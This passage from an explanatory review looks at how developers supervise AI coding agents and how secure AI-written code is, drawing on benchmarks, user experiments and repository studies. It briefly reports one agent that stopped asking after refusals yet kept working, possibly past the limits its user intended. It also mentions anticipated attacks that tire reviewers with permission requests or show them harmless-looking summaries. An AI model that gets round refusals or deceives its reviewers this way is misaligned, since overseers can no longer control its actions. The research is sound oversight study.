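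Interviewees also complained about the number of requests. One said that reading them defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Others blamed deadlines. A developer with three hours to deliver described having the agent generate the code, testing whether it worked and shipping it without reading any of it. Three interviewees paid less attention because they worked in a controlled environment and trusted it to contain mistakes. This is reasonable if the environment does limit what the agent can reach.

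In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. On another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so some evidently believe they can do so without reading carefully. These answers are hard to reconcile with the behavior of Anthropic's testers, who refused about one dangerous command in seven, although the two groups differed and the testers had less at stake.

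Many practitioners check requests more carefully when they look risky. About 77% said they did so when an agent asked to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. This uses limited attention efficiently, but it works only if dangerous commands look dangerous, and the build command in Zhong and colleagues' example does not. Attackers could exploit this habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites Google DeepMind's work on anticipated attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

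Refusing a request blocks only that command, even if the developer meant to rule out the whole idea. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits they had tried to set. Agents commonly look for another route after a refusal, though the new route is often safer.

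### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users may have stopped relying on approval because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

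Wu and colleagues' survey gives this some support, since 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers mostly step in to correct the agent's direction. In the survey, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. In Anthropic's data, developers most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction.

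Watching an agent work is a good defense against mistakes that unfold slowly. A developer who sees the agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it after a minute and lose little. But a command that deletes a folder or sends out a password may finish before the developer has read it.

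## How often is the suggested code insecure?

SQL injection, the flaw in the earlier hotel example, comes from the way a program builds its database query. Suppose a developer asks a code-suggestion tool for a function that finds bookings by surname. The function has to send the database a query in SQL, the language that most databases use. One common way to write it in Python joins the surname to the rest of the query:

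```python
query = "SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

If a visitor types Patel, the database looks for bookings under that name, as intended. But a visitor can instead type `' OR '1'='1`, and the database then receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the surname early, so the database treats what follows as part of the command. It returns every booking for which the surname is blank or 1 equals 1, which means all of them. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command and the surname apart:

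```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = %s", (surname,))
```

The `%s` is a placeholder for the surname, which the database library treats only as a value. If someone enters the same malicious text, the database searches for a guest with that text as a surname and finds nobody.

A developer might test either version by storing bookings for Patel and Jones, searching for Patel and checking that only Patel's booking comes back. Both versions pass this test, and both pass a search for a guest who doesn't exist. Searching for O'Brien would reveal the difference, because the apostrophe causes an error in the first version's query, but the developer has to think to try such a name. Researchers who want to know how often a tool writes the unsafe version therefore have to look for the vulnerability itself.

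### Early tests of Copilot

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) ran the first systematic test, reported in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, while Copilot was a free preview. They started from a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses published by MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue, and dropped seven that didn't suit their method. For each of the other 18, they prepared three unfinished programs, or scenarios. None contained the weakness at first, but a programmer could easily introduce it by completing the program in the most obvious way. One scenario, for example, needed code to remove a visitor's email address from a mailing list in a database.

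The researchers asked Copilot for up to 25 suggestions per scenario and discarded duplicates and code that would not compile. They checked most of the remaining programs with CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool, and the rest by hand. They later added 17 variations on one database prompt and 18 scenarios in Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware.

| Part of the experiment | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable |
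|---|---|---|---|
| C | 25 | 513 | 258 (50%) |
| Python | 29 | 571 | 219 (38%) |
| Python, variations on one database prompt | 17 | 407 | 152 (37%) |
| Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28%) |
| Total | 89 | 1,689 | 685 (41%) |

These figures led to the widely repeated claim that 40% of Copilot's code is insecure. The differences between languages are hard to interpret, since each language had its own scenarios and weaknesses. Copilot also struggled to write valid Verilog, and the 28% covers only the valid programs. Developers tend to look at the first suggestion rather than all 25, but the rate was similar for first suggestions alone, which were vulnerable in 24 of the 54 main scenarios (44%).

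The share of vulnerable suggestions varied more by type of flaw. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser, about 19% of suggestions were vulnerable. For path traversal, in which a visitor requests a file name that leads out of the permitted folder, 60% were vulnerable, including every top suggestion.

In variations on the database prompt, Copilot followed the surrounding code closely. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 suggestions allowed SQL injection. When Pearce and colleagues added another database function written safely, 0 of 18 did. When they wrote that function unsafely, 17 of 18 did. Asking for code "in a secure manner" produced 10 vulnerable suggestions out of 25. The difference from 6 is too small to show that the request did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

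The preview version of Copilot is long gone, so its 40% is a historical figure. Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python scenarios with a newer version and reported that the vulnerable share had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%. (The earlier figure should be 38.4%. Their table lists one vulnerable suggestion in a scenario where Pearce and colleagues had found 11.)

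Progress was uneven. One scenario asks for a web page that runs the system's "ping" command on an address the visitor supplies. If the code pastes the address straight into the command, the visitor can add a second command and the server will run that too. This flaw, called command injection, appeared in 15 of 23 suggestions (65%) in 2021 and 10 of 22 (45%) in the replication. With so few suggestions, the drop could be chance. The top suggestion, which a developer accepts by pressing Tab, was safe in the original test but vulnerable in the new one.

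In another scenario, where the code reads data in the YAML format, the vulnerable share rose from 5 of 19 to 17 of 22. One of the largest improvements was in a scenario about storing passwords, where vulnerable suggestions fell from 18 of 20 to none of 10. But Majdinasab and colleagues chose not to consider how strongly the passwords were scrambled, and weak scrambling was a common fault in the original results. Some of the overall improvement therefore comes from more lenient marking.

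### Does Copilot repeat human mistakes?

A vulnerability rate is more informative when compared with the rate for people doing the same work. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) tested Copilot on 153 recorded cases in which a human developer had introduced a vulnerability into a C or C++ project. They took each file as it was just before the mistake, deleted everything from the place where the developer went on to make it, and accepted Copilot's first suggestion.

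Copilot reproduced the human's vulnerability in 51 cases (33.3%) and wrote the later fix in 39 (25.5%). In the other 63 (41.2%), it wrote code that matched neither, which nobody checked for other flaws. Results varied by type of flaw, and Copilot never produced the fix where the human had failed to validate input.

Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. Their design can't really support this, because they selected only cases where a person had introduced a flaw, which makes the human failure rate 100%. A second programmer, given the same unfinished files, would probably have avoided many of the flaws too. The experiment also contains no cases where the person wrote safe code and Copilot might have introduced a flaw. It does show that Copilot did not simply reproduce the mistakes in public code, although some of the fixes may have been in its training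 data.

### Newer models on short tasks

Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported vulnerabilities in 45% of cases. The company, which sells tools for finding and fixing flaws in code, has tested new models several times since that report came out in July 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the method. The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four types of flaw. In each, the model completes a function from a comment that describes what it should do, and both a safe and an unsafe version would work. The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the result.

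In July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* reported an average security pass rate of 56%, almost unchanged from a year earlier, although nearly all the code was free of syntax errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six of the 11 new models scored between 50% and 53%.

Three months later, on 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Jeroen Vonk (2026), a blogger who builds a website with Claude Code, concluded from the breakdown that most of the progress was on an easier kind of flaw. The table combines his figures with Veracode's for the spring.

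| Share of tasks passed | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 13% |

Models now write safe database queries most of the time. They still fail most tests for log injection, in which an attacker's text adds false entries to a program's records. Log injection is usually less dangerous than SQL injection, which can expose a whole database, but both count equally towards the average. A model that passed 13% of the log injection tasks and all the other tasks would score about 78%.

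Vonk also noticed that the figures are inconsistent. The October results for the four types of flaw average 50.4%, well below the headline 62%. An unequal number of tasks can't explain the gap if Veracode still uses five for each combination. The July figures have a similar gap. Veracode reported averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose ones, and no weighting of the two could produce the headline 56%. The headline figures may cover only the newest models, while the breakdowns include older ones. If so, the newest models have improved on cross-site scripting by much more than three points, and Vonk's conclusion is too pessimistic.

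The average can also rise without any particular model improving, because Veracode compared 11 models in July and 18 in October. The company described a score of 73% as a record, up from 68%, but a year earlier Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. On 80 tasks, one percentage point is less than one task. The best score has therefore hardly changed in a year, even if the typical model has improved.

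Veracode recommends its own products in its announcements, so it has a commercial reason to stress the failures, but some independent results point the same way. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 Python prompts and ran each model 20 times. The scanners CodeQL and Bandit found no problems in 54% of first drafts from Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the four. The figure was 47% for Sonnet 4.6, 35% for the newer Sonnet 5, and 31% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. These rates aren't directly comparable with Veracode's, because the prompts came from a collection built around known weaknesses and a draft failed if either scanner gave any warning. Still, the drop from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 shows that a newer model in the same family doesn't always write safer code.

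### Whole tasks in real projects

Completing one function is closer to what Copilot did in 2021 than to what a coding agent does when it explores a project and edits several files. Newer benchmarks (standard tasks for comparing models) try to cover the work agents do, and some also check that the code does its job. Pearce and colleagues didn't check this, so a program that did nothing useful could count as secure.

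In two benchmarks from 2025, much of the code that worked was insecure. For *BaxBench*, Vero and colleagues had models write the server side of web applications and then attacked the results. The best model produced working code for about 62% of tasks, and on average the researchers could break into about half of each model's working programs. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 200 feature requests from open-source projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet completed 61% of them correctly but only 10.5% both correctly and securely, so more than four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. Those models are now old, and Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose requests that human programmers had previously implemented insecurely.

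Researchers have since built harder tests for newer agents. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tests six leading agents on 150 scenarios based on real vulnerabilities. Each scenario becomes three tasks: writing a function, a file, or changes across a project. Because the vulnerability stays the same across all three, the benchmark can isolate the effect of task size. Comparisons between older benchmarks can't do this because both the task size and the vulnerabilities differ.

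*A.S.E 2.0* (2026) examines what a coding agent reads before it writes code. Its 145 tasks come from publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, two experts marked the code elsewhere in the project that is relevant to security. This might include a function that checks whether a file name stays inside the permitted folder. A programmer who doesn't know about that function may write a weaker check, or none at all, instead of calling it.

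Agents came across the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of their runs. They tended to look for the code they needed to make the feature work. These figures are not vulnerability rates, because an agent can sometimes write a safe check of its own without having seen the project's. But tests on isolated functions don't detect when an agent has overlooked a project's safeguard, and a human reviewer may miss it too if the safeguard doesn't appear in the diff.

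Insecure code already in a project can also lead an agent to add more. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) investigates this effect and describes the models' growing capability as "orthogonal" to the security of their code. Copilot showed a similar effect in 2021, when one unsafe function nearby made 17 of its 18 suggestions unsafe. An agent reads far more of a project than early Copilot did, which gives it more chances to copy both good and bad examples.

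### What these rates mean

A 40% failure rate on a security benchmark can overstate how often a tool writes vulnerable code in ordinary use, because benchmark designers choose tasks that offer an opening for a particular flaw. Much ordinary code, such as a function that counts days, offers few. If one task in twenty carried such a risk and the tool failed 40% of those, 2% of all tasks would produce vulnerable code. A team that accepted 1,000 changes a year would still take in 20 vulnerable ones before review. The one in twenty is only an illustration, since the real share depends on the project. A payment service, for example, handles hostile input far more often than a private script.

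Prompts that don't mention security are a reasonable test of a tool's default behaviour, and many developers do ask only for a feature. But these tests don't measure what happens when a developer clearly asks for safe code. Pearce and colleagues found that a short comment didn't improve Copilot's code, but that result is a poor guide to current models, which follow instructions far better. Veracode also tested the models without the tests, scanners and reviewers that an agent or its user might add, so its pass rates describe first drafts of code.

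Scanners miss some real flaws and report others that don't exist. Pearce and colleagues marked code as vulnerable only when the flaw was definite, and looked only for the weakness each scenario was designed around. In one case, Copilot's code passed a visitor's name to another part of the program that might have made it safe to display, so they didn't mark the code as vulnerable. Both choices would make their figures too low for the scenarios they used.

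A scanner can also flag code that is safe in context. On Vonk's website, a form rejects line breaks in email addresses before another part of the program handles them, which stops an attacker from forging a log entry. Someone who saw only the later function might call it vulnerable. Attacking the finished program, as Vero and colleagues did, avoids most false alarms but misses any flaw the researchers didn't prepare an attack for.

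A flaw in the code may not be exploitable. Pearce and colleagues didn't assess exploitability, because it depends on where the program runs and who can reach it. The unsafe hotel query is an urgent problem on a public website but a much smaller one in a script that only its author uses.

These rates don't show that the tools write worse code than people do. Asare and colleagues mention a 2022 report by the software company Synopsys in which 81% of 2,049 codebases contained at least one vulnerability. This shows that human programmers also leave many flaws in their code, but a codebase can contain thousands of functions, so the 81% can't be compared with Veracode's 44% of tasks. A fair comparison would give programmers the same tasks, with equally little said about security, and check their code with the same scanner. Experiments with human participants come closer to this. Without such a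 comparison, the benchmarks are a reason to check AI-written code, but they don't show that it needs more checking than a colleague's.

### Why working code improves faster than secure code

The hotel example suggests one reason. Both versions of the query return the right bookings, so training that rewards a model for passing functional tests rewards both equally, and can make the model much better at writing working queries without steering it toward safe ones. Developers' feedback has the same weakness, because a user notices at once when a search fails but may never learn that it exposes the database. Veracode argues that companies have therefore competed on how quickly their tools produce working code.

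Models also learn from public code that contains old mistakes. Veracode suspects this is why they do so badly in Java, which has a vast stock of code from before modern safeguards. According to Vonk, models passed only 31% of Java tasks in October, compared with 57% to 64% in the other three languages. But old mistakes can't be the whole explanation, since public code is also full of SQL queries built by joining strings, and models now avoid these in more than four tasks out of five. Decades of tutorials and warnings teach parameterised queries as standard. Programmers seldom clean text before logging it, so models have probably seen far fewer good examples of that.

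Veracode gives a different explanation for the poor results on log injection and cross-site scripting. To avoid these flaws, a programmer has to trace a visitor's text to where the program displays or records it, and Veracode argues that language models are badly suited to this. That plausibly explains failures in large projects, where the text may pass through several files, but it is less convincing for Veracode's own tasks, each of which asks for a single function. A model that can trace a bug through a large program can presumably follow a variable through a few lines, so it may simply not treat log entries as a security matter unless asked.

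Models that reason at length before answering seem to do slightly better. They averaged 56% in Veracode's July report, compared with 51% for the others, and the company suggests that the reasoning acts as a form of internal review. Newer models are more likely to reason, however, so part of the difference may reflect other improvements.

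## Do people write less secure code with an assistant?

Whether people write less secure code with an assistant depends on how often its suggestions are vulnerable, how often developers reject, edit or replace those suggestions, and how often they would make mistakes without help. Suppose 40% of a tool's suggestions for some task are vulnerable, about the rate that Pearce and colleagues measured, and the developer catches and fixes half of the bad ones. The finished code is then vulnerable 20% of the time. That is more secure than the work of someone who would write vulnerable code 30% of the time alone, but less secure than the work of someone who would do so 10% of the time.

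Researchers measure the difference by giving comparable people the same task with and without the tool. Five such experiments appeared between 2022 and 2026. All tested assistants (tools that complete a person's code or answer their questions) rather than coding agents.

### Experiments with early models

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, randomly divided 58 people, nearly all computer science students, into two equal groups. Both groups had two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves and easily make mistakes. One group had a Copilot-like assistant that the researchers had built using an early version of Codex. Three of the researchers then read all the code for flaws without knowing which group had written it.

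Students with and without the assistant produced severe flaws at about the same rate. Those with the assistant had fewer per line of code, by as much as 22% on one measure, but slightly more per function, at 2.21 compared with 2.09 among functions that compiled. The assisted students wrote longer programs, which lowers the rate per line. They also completed more functions, so their code contained more severe flaws in total, 451 compared with 290.

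Sandoval and colleagues traced the origin of 564 flaws in the assisted group's code. The students wrote 63% of them by hand, and about 36% came from suggestions they accepted, sometimes after editing. Since the students also wrote about 60% of the code, their code and the model's had similar rates of flaws.

The researchers traced one serious memory error through the recordings of 24 students. In 17 cases, the tool suggested the error before it appeared in the student's file. In the other seven, the student made the mistake first, and in five of those the tool then suggested it too. One student saw 69 suggestions containing the error and accepted five.

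Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They recruited 47 people, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 33 access to a more capable version of Codex. The other 14 did not have it, but everyone could search the web. The researchers scored five short tasks.

| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without |
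|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assistant's code often worked but left out a protection. In the folder task, it typically checked only whether the requested path began with `/safedir`. A path such as `/safedir/../passwords` passes that check, even though the `..` leads back out of the folder. People who got this right either already knew about the problem or found it while searching the web, and those with the assistant may have searched less.

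The evidence is weaker than Perry and colleagues' claim of "significantly less secure code" suggests. When they pooled the tasks and adjusted for people's experience and security training, the p-value was 0.056. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05 to call a result significant. No individual task showed a significant effect in the adjusted analysis after they corrected for running several tests.

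One of the most striking results, on SQL injection, is uncertain. The paper's text reports the flaw in 36% of solutions written with the assistant and 7% of those written without it, but its table gives 21% for the group without. In that group of 14, 7% is one person and 21% is three, and with three the gap between the groups could easily be chance. Four of the five tasks still point towards harm, so the experiment is reasonable but not strong evidence that this version of Codex made such code less secure.

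Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, who had earlier tested Copilot on recorded human mistakes, studied people using it in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023). They asked 25 participants, mostly graduate students, to solve two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without. They scored each solution from 0 (every flaw they were looking for) to 100 (none). On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median score was 82 with or without Copilot. On the harder one, processing a file of transactions, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without.

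This is weak evidence that Copilot improves security on complex tasks, although later papers cite it as support for that claim. The comparison on the harder problem rests on 18 working solutions, and the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.36). The average scores differed by less than seven points, or less than one flaw out of a possible 12. Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine scored higher without it.

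Asare and colleagues suggest that people struggling to get anything working may stop thinking about security, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions stays the same. That is plausible, but the experiment is too small to support it.

### Newer tools and working developers

The largest experiment used a web application, which is closer to everyday work. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork and split them into three groups of 53. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one used the paid version. Participants wrote the parts of a Python website that let users register, log in and manage a list of links. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security but didn't tell them the study was about AI.

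Each of the 138 working solutions could score up to five points, one per protection. One of the protections was against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious site makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend.

| Share of solutions with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
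| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Average score out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

Average scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.077). The improvements were mainly in password storage and SQL injection. Veracode's tests of models without users show a similar pattern, with good results on SQL injection and cryptography but poor ones on cross-site scripting. People seem to gain most from an assistant on tasks that the model itself handles reliably.

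Jost and colleagues found that programming experience had a significant effect. About five more years raised the odds of getting each protection right by 23%. (One sentence in the paper says 43%, but the results table and another sentence give 23%.) Paid Gemini raised the odds by an estimated 54%, but that estimate is less precise, and its p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.065 when the researchers corrected for comparing three groups. Paid Gemini may therefore have helped more than five years of experience, but it may also have helped very little. The effect sizes don't support as sharp a contrast as the researchers draw when they conclude that Gemini can't replace experience.

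Developers had more difficulty in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). The study's 44 professionals each completed two Java tasks, one with Copilot running OpenAI's GPT-4o and one without any AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, which gives a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The researchers told participants that they would assess the code for correctness and security.

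Copilot helped people get the code working. Everyone completed the connection task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without.

Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, no one checked that the server's certificate matched the intended address, so an attacker with a certificate for a different server could have intercepted the traffic. Eighteen of the 22 people with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it also chose an outdated form of encryption or left the version unspecified. All the Gmail programs that the researchers analysed lacked several recommended protections, including one that ties Google's reply to the session that requested it.

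No solution in either group was fully secure, so we can learn little about Copilot's effect from that result. The individual flaws are more informative, and they differed little between the groups. Copilot had a clearer effect on the number of insecure programs that worked, which doubled from 10 to 20 on the Gmail task. Because a program has to run before it can expose anyone's email, an assistant can increase the total risk without making the average program less secure. However, some of the unaided developers would presumably have finished if they'd had more time.

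### People rarely ask for secure code

Perry and colleagues also found that the assistant gave people misplaced confidence. On every task, participants who had it rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Participants with insecure answers also tended to trust the assistant more. In the folder task, they gave it an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 from those with secure answers. One participant, unsure about a detail of an encryption key, said, "I'll trust my AI for now," and planned to test the code later.

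Developers overrate their code without AI too. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, every solution had flaws, but only three people said their work was insecure after using Copilot, and only eight did after working alone. This difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' result, but it was not statistically significant. In Jost and colleagues' study, all three groups rated the security of their code similarly, although the average solution had fewer than half of the five protections.

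Developers also seldom mention security when they ask an assistant for code. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, only 1% of prompts did. In Mousavi and colleagues' study, seven of the 44 participants mentioned it, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, saw the same thing with a more recent tool. They interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them program with Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google. None of the 14 mentioned security in the first prompt, even though some had just described the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. (One passage in the paper says that 12 of the 14 left it out, but the rest of the paper consistently says all of them did.)

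Only two of the engineers caught security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. One was building a feature that lets users edit their profiles. The agent's code took the user's identity from the request, and the engineer saw at once that anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other engineer asked the agent, once it had finished, whether any security concerns remained. It described a way attackers could overload the service, which the engineer hadn't considered. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

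Bappy and colleagues argue that AI tools have moved security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, but their study can't establish this because it didn't compare participants with people working unaided. Mousavi and colleagues cite a 2019 study of freelancers as evidence that developers need clear instructions to write secure code, so the habit of leaving security out is older than these tools. The sessions in Bappy and colleagues' study were also low-stakes, and one participant who was happy with the result said it wouldn't have been good enough at work. Still, the sessions show that engineers who understand a risk may not mention it when they ask for code.

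Experience made no clear difference in these sessions, which seems to conflict with Jost and colleagues' result. But with only two successes among 14 people, the study could hardly have detected a difference.

Mousavi and colleagues tested whether Copilot would have improved the security of participants' code if asked. They added a final request to the saved Copilot conversations of 38 participants, asking it to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". In the connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated encryption and the one program that accepted any certificate. It added the missing check on the server's address in 42% of cases and gave relevant advice in nearly half of the rest.

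The same request helped much less with the Gmail programs. Copilot recommended protecting stored passwords and access tokens, but the methods it suggested, such as hidden files, were weak. It didn't mention several of the missing protections. A general request for security seems to help most with flaws the model readily recognises, and a developer who doesn't know about the others has no reason to ask about them.

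Two participants raised security during the experiment. One told Copilot to act as a security expert, but its first answer still contained all three flaws that the researchers found in the connection task. When the participant asked it to double-check, it fixed the most serious one, which would have made the program trust any server. The other participant asked for a security review of a working Gmail program and received useful recommendations, but did not follow them.

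### Why the results differ

The two earliest experiments disagree partly because their tasks differed. Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks required knowing about a particular protection or a safe library. For signing messages, Codex often suggested libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure, and someone who accepted the code might never see the warning. Sandoval and colleagues' task mostly tested careful handling of memory, where students made the same sorts of mistakes as the model. Perry and colleagues' only task in C showed no clear harm either, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

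Perry and colleagues used the more capable version of Codex and got the worse result, so the age of the model doesn't explain that early disagreement. Better models may help explain why the 2026 experiments found no harm. For example, current assistants usually suggest scrambling passwords before storing them, which 40% of Jost and colleagues' unaided developers failed to do securely. But the newer experiments also used different tasks and more experienced people, which may be part of the reason.

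Participants' instructions matter too. Asare, Jost, Mousavi and their respective colleagues all told people to write secure code or said they would assess security, and Perry and colleagues described the tasks as security-related. At work, developers are often asked for a feature with no mention of security. Leaving out the reminder would probably make code less secure with or without an assistant, but it isn't obvious which group's code would get worse by more. Unaided developers might forget a protection that the assistant adds by default, while developers with an assistant might stop checking its work. None of the experiments compared people who had the reminder with people who didn't.

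Most of the researchers also judged security only in code that worked or nearly worked. This avoids counting broken programs as secure, but it can distort the comparison. On the Gmail task, the 10 people who succeeded without Copilot were probably more skilled on average than the 20 who succeeded with it, so comparing the two groups could make Copilot look worse for security than it is. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 53 people using free Gemini submitted code that didn't work, compared with 3 of the 53 using the paid version, so the groups they scored were no longer quite random.

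Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, recommend recording how many samples each group loses in this way and collecting enough to allow for the losses. They also recommend "species-fair" comparisons, in which people and models get identical instructions and computing environments. Earlier comparisons often fell short of this. In one, a single person wrote all the human code. In another, the models worked from descriptions that the researchers extracted from finished human programs, so their task differed from the programmers' task.

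Egli and Balebako prefer automated measurements because other researchers can repeat them exactly. But automated tools can miss vulnerabilities. When Asare and colleagues tried CodeQL on their own test samples, it found none of the vulnerabilities, so they checked the code by hand, as Sandoval and colleagues did. Checking by hand limits how many participants a study can include.

A non-significant result in a small study doesn't show that the tool has no effect, because the study may have had too few people to detect one. Asare and colleagues had 18 solutions to the harder problem, so they could have missed a sizeable benefit or harm.

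Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, a method from medicine in which researchers decide in advance how much harm they would tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. They set the limit at a 10% increase in severe flaws per line of code. The data ruled out a larger increase in functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to rule it out in functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06), which are the ones people are most likely to use. The 10% limit is a matter of judgement, as the researchers acknowledge, and a bank might want a stricter one.

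Jost and colleagues didn't run such a test, but their confidence intervals give similar information. For free Gemini, the 95% interval for the change in the odds of getting each protection right runs from a 12% fall to a 93% rise. For the paid version, it runs from a 6% rise to a 125% rise, before any correction for comparing several groups. A large harm is therefore unlikely, at least for this kind of website. This is the best evidence so far that a recent assistant doesn't make developers' code much less secure. But it covers only one task and five types of flaw, and even the group with the best average score left out most of the protections.

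### From assistants to agents

In all five experiments, people could shape the code as they worked. Sandoval and colleagues' students wrote most of theirs by hand. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. Jost and colleagues' participants reported adopting a little over half of Gemini's suggestions. People are far from reliable at filtering out insecure suggestions, and professionals in an experiment by Oh and colleagues wrote more insecure code when the researchers had deliberately poisoned the tool. But someone who accepts an agent's work largely unread filters almost nothing, so the security of the result depends much more on how often the model writes flawed code. An agent can also run tests and security scans that an early assistant could not, which may partly make up for the lack of human review.

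Most security research on agents doesn't study the people who use them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, notes that in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, most of the agents' working solutions were insecure even when the request hinted at the vulnerability. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) compares neutral and security-focused prompts across 400 complete web applications built by two agents. It finds the exposure in the libraries the agents chose rather than in the security requirements themselves.

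Neither work compares the agents with developers building the same software by hand. Bappy and colleagues watched people use an agent, but nobody in their study did the same tasks without one.

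## How many of these flaws reach software in use?

An insecure suggestion can cause harm only if a developer keeps it, releases the program and leaves the flaw where an attacker can reach it. Laboratory tests and experiments stop before that point, so researchers study public projects on GitHub, where anyone can read the code and its history. They first have to work out which parts a model wrote.

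### Finding AI-written code

Git, the program most developers use to track changes, saves each set of changes as a commit, with an author's name, an email address and a short message. A commit has no field for the tool that wrote the code, so researchers look for traces that some tools leave. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories (projects with their histories) for four kinds of trace.

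| Trace | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | OpenHands, a coding agent, commits under its own name and email address | Agents that commit under the developer's name |
| Commit message | A line naming Claude as co-author | Commits whose developer removed the line or switched it off |
| Author's name | "(aider)" after the name of a developer who uses the tool Aider | Developers who leave the suffix off |
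| Configuration file | A file of standing instructions for Copilot | Which code, if any, the tool wrote |

A search for an AI agent's commits can miss nearly all of them if it relies on one kind of trace, such as the account name. In the October 2025 snapshot of the data, Claude Code's bot account had made 28,154 commits. Searching commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. OpenAI's Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests in a separate dataset, but Khosravani and Mockus could find only 843 of its commits. Projects often squash a pull request into one new commit when they merge it, which removes the agent's name.

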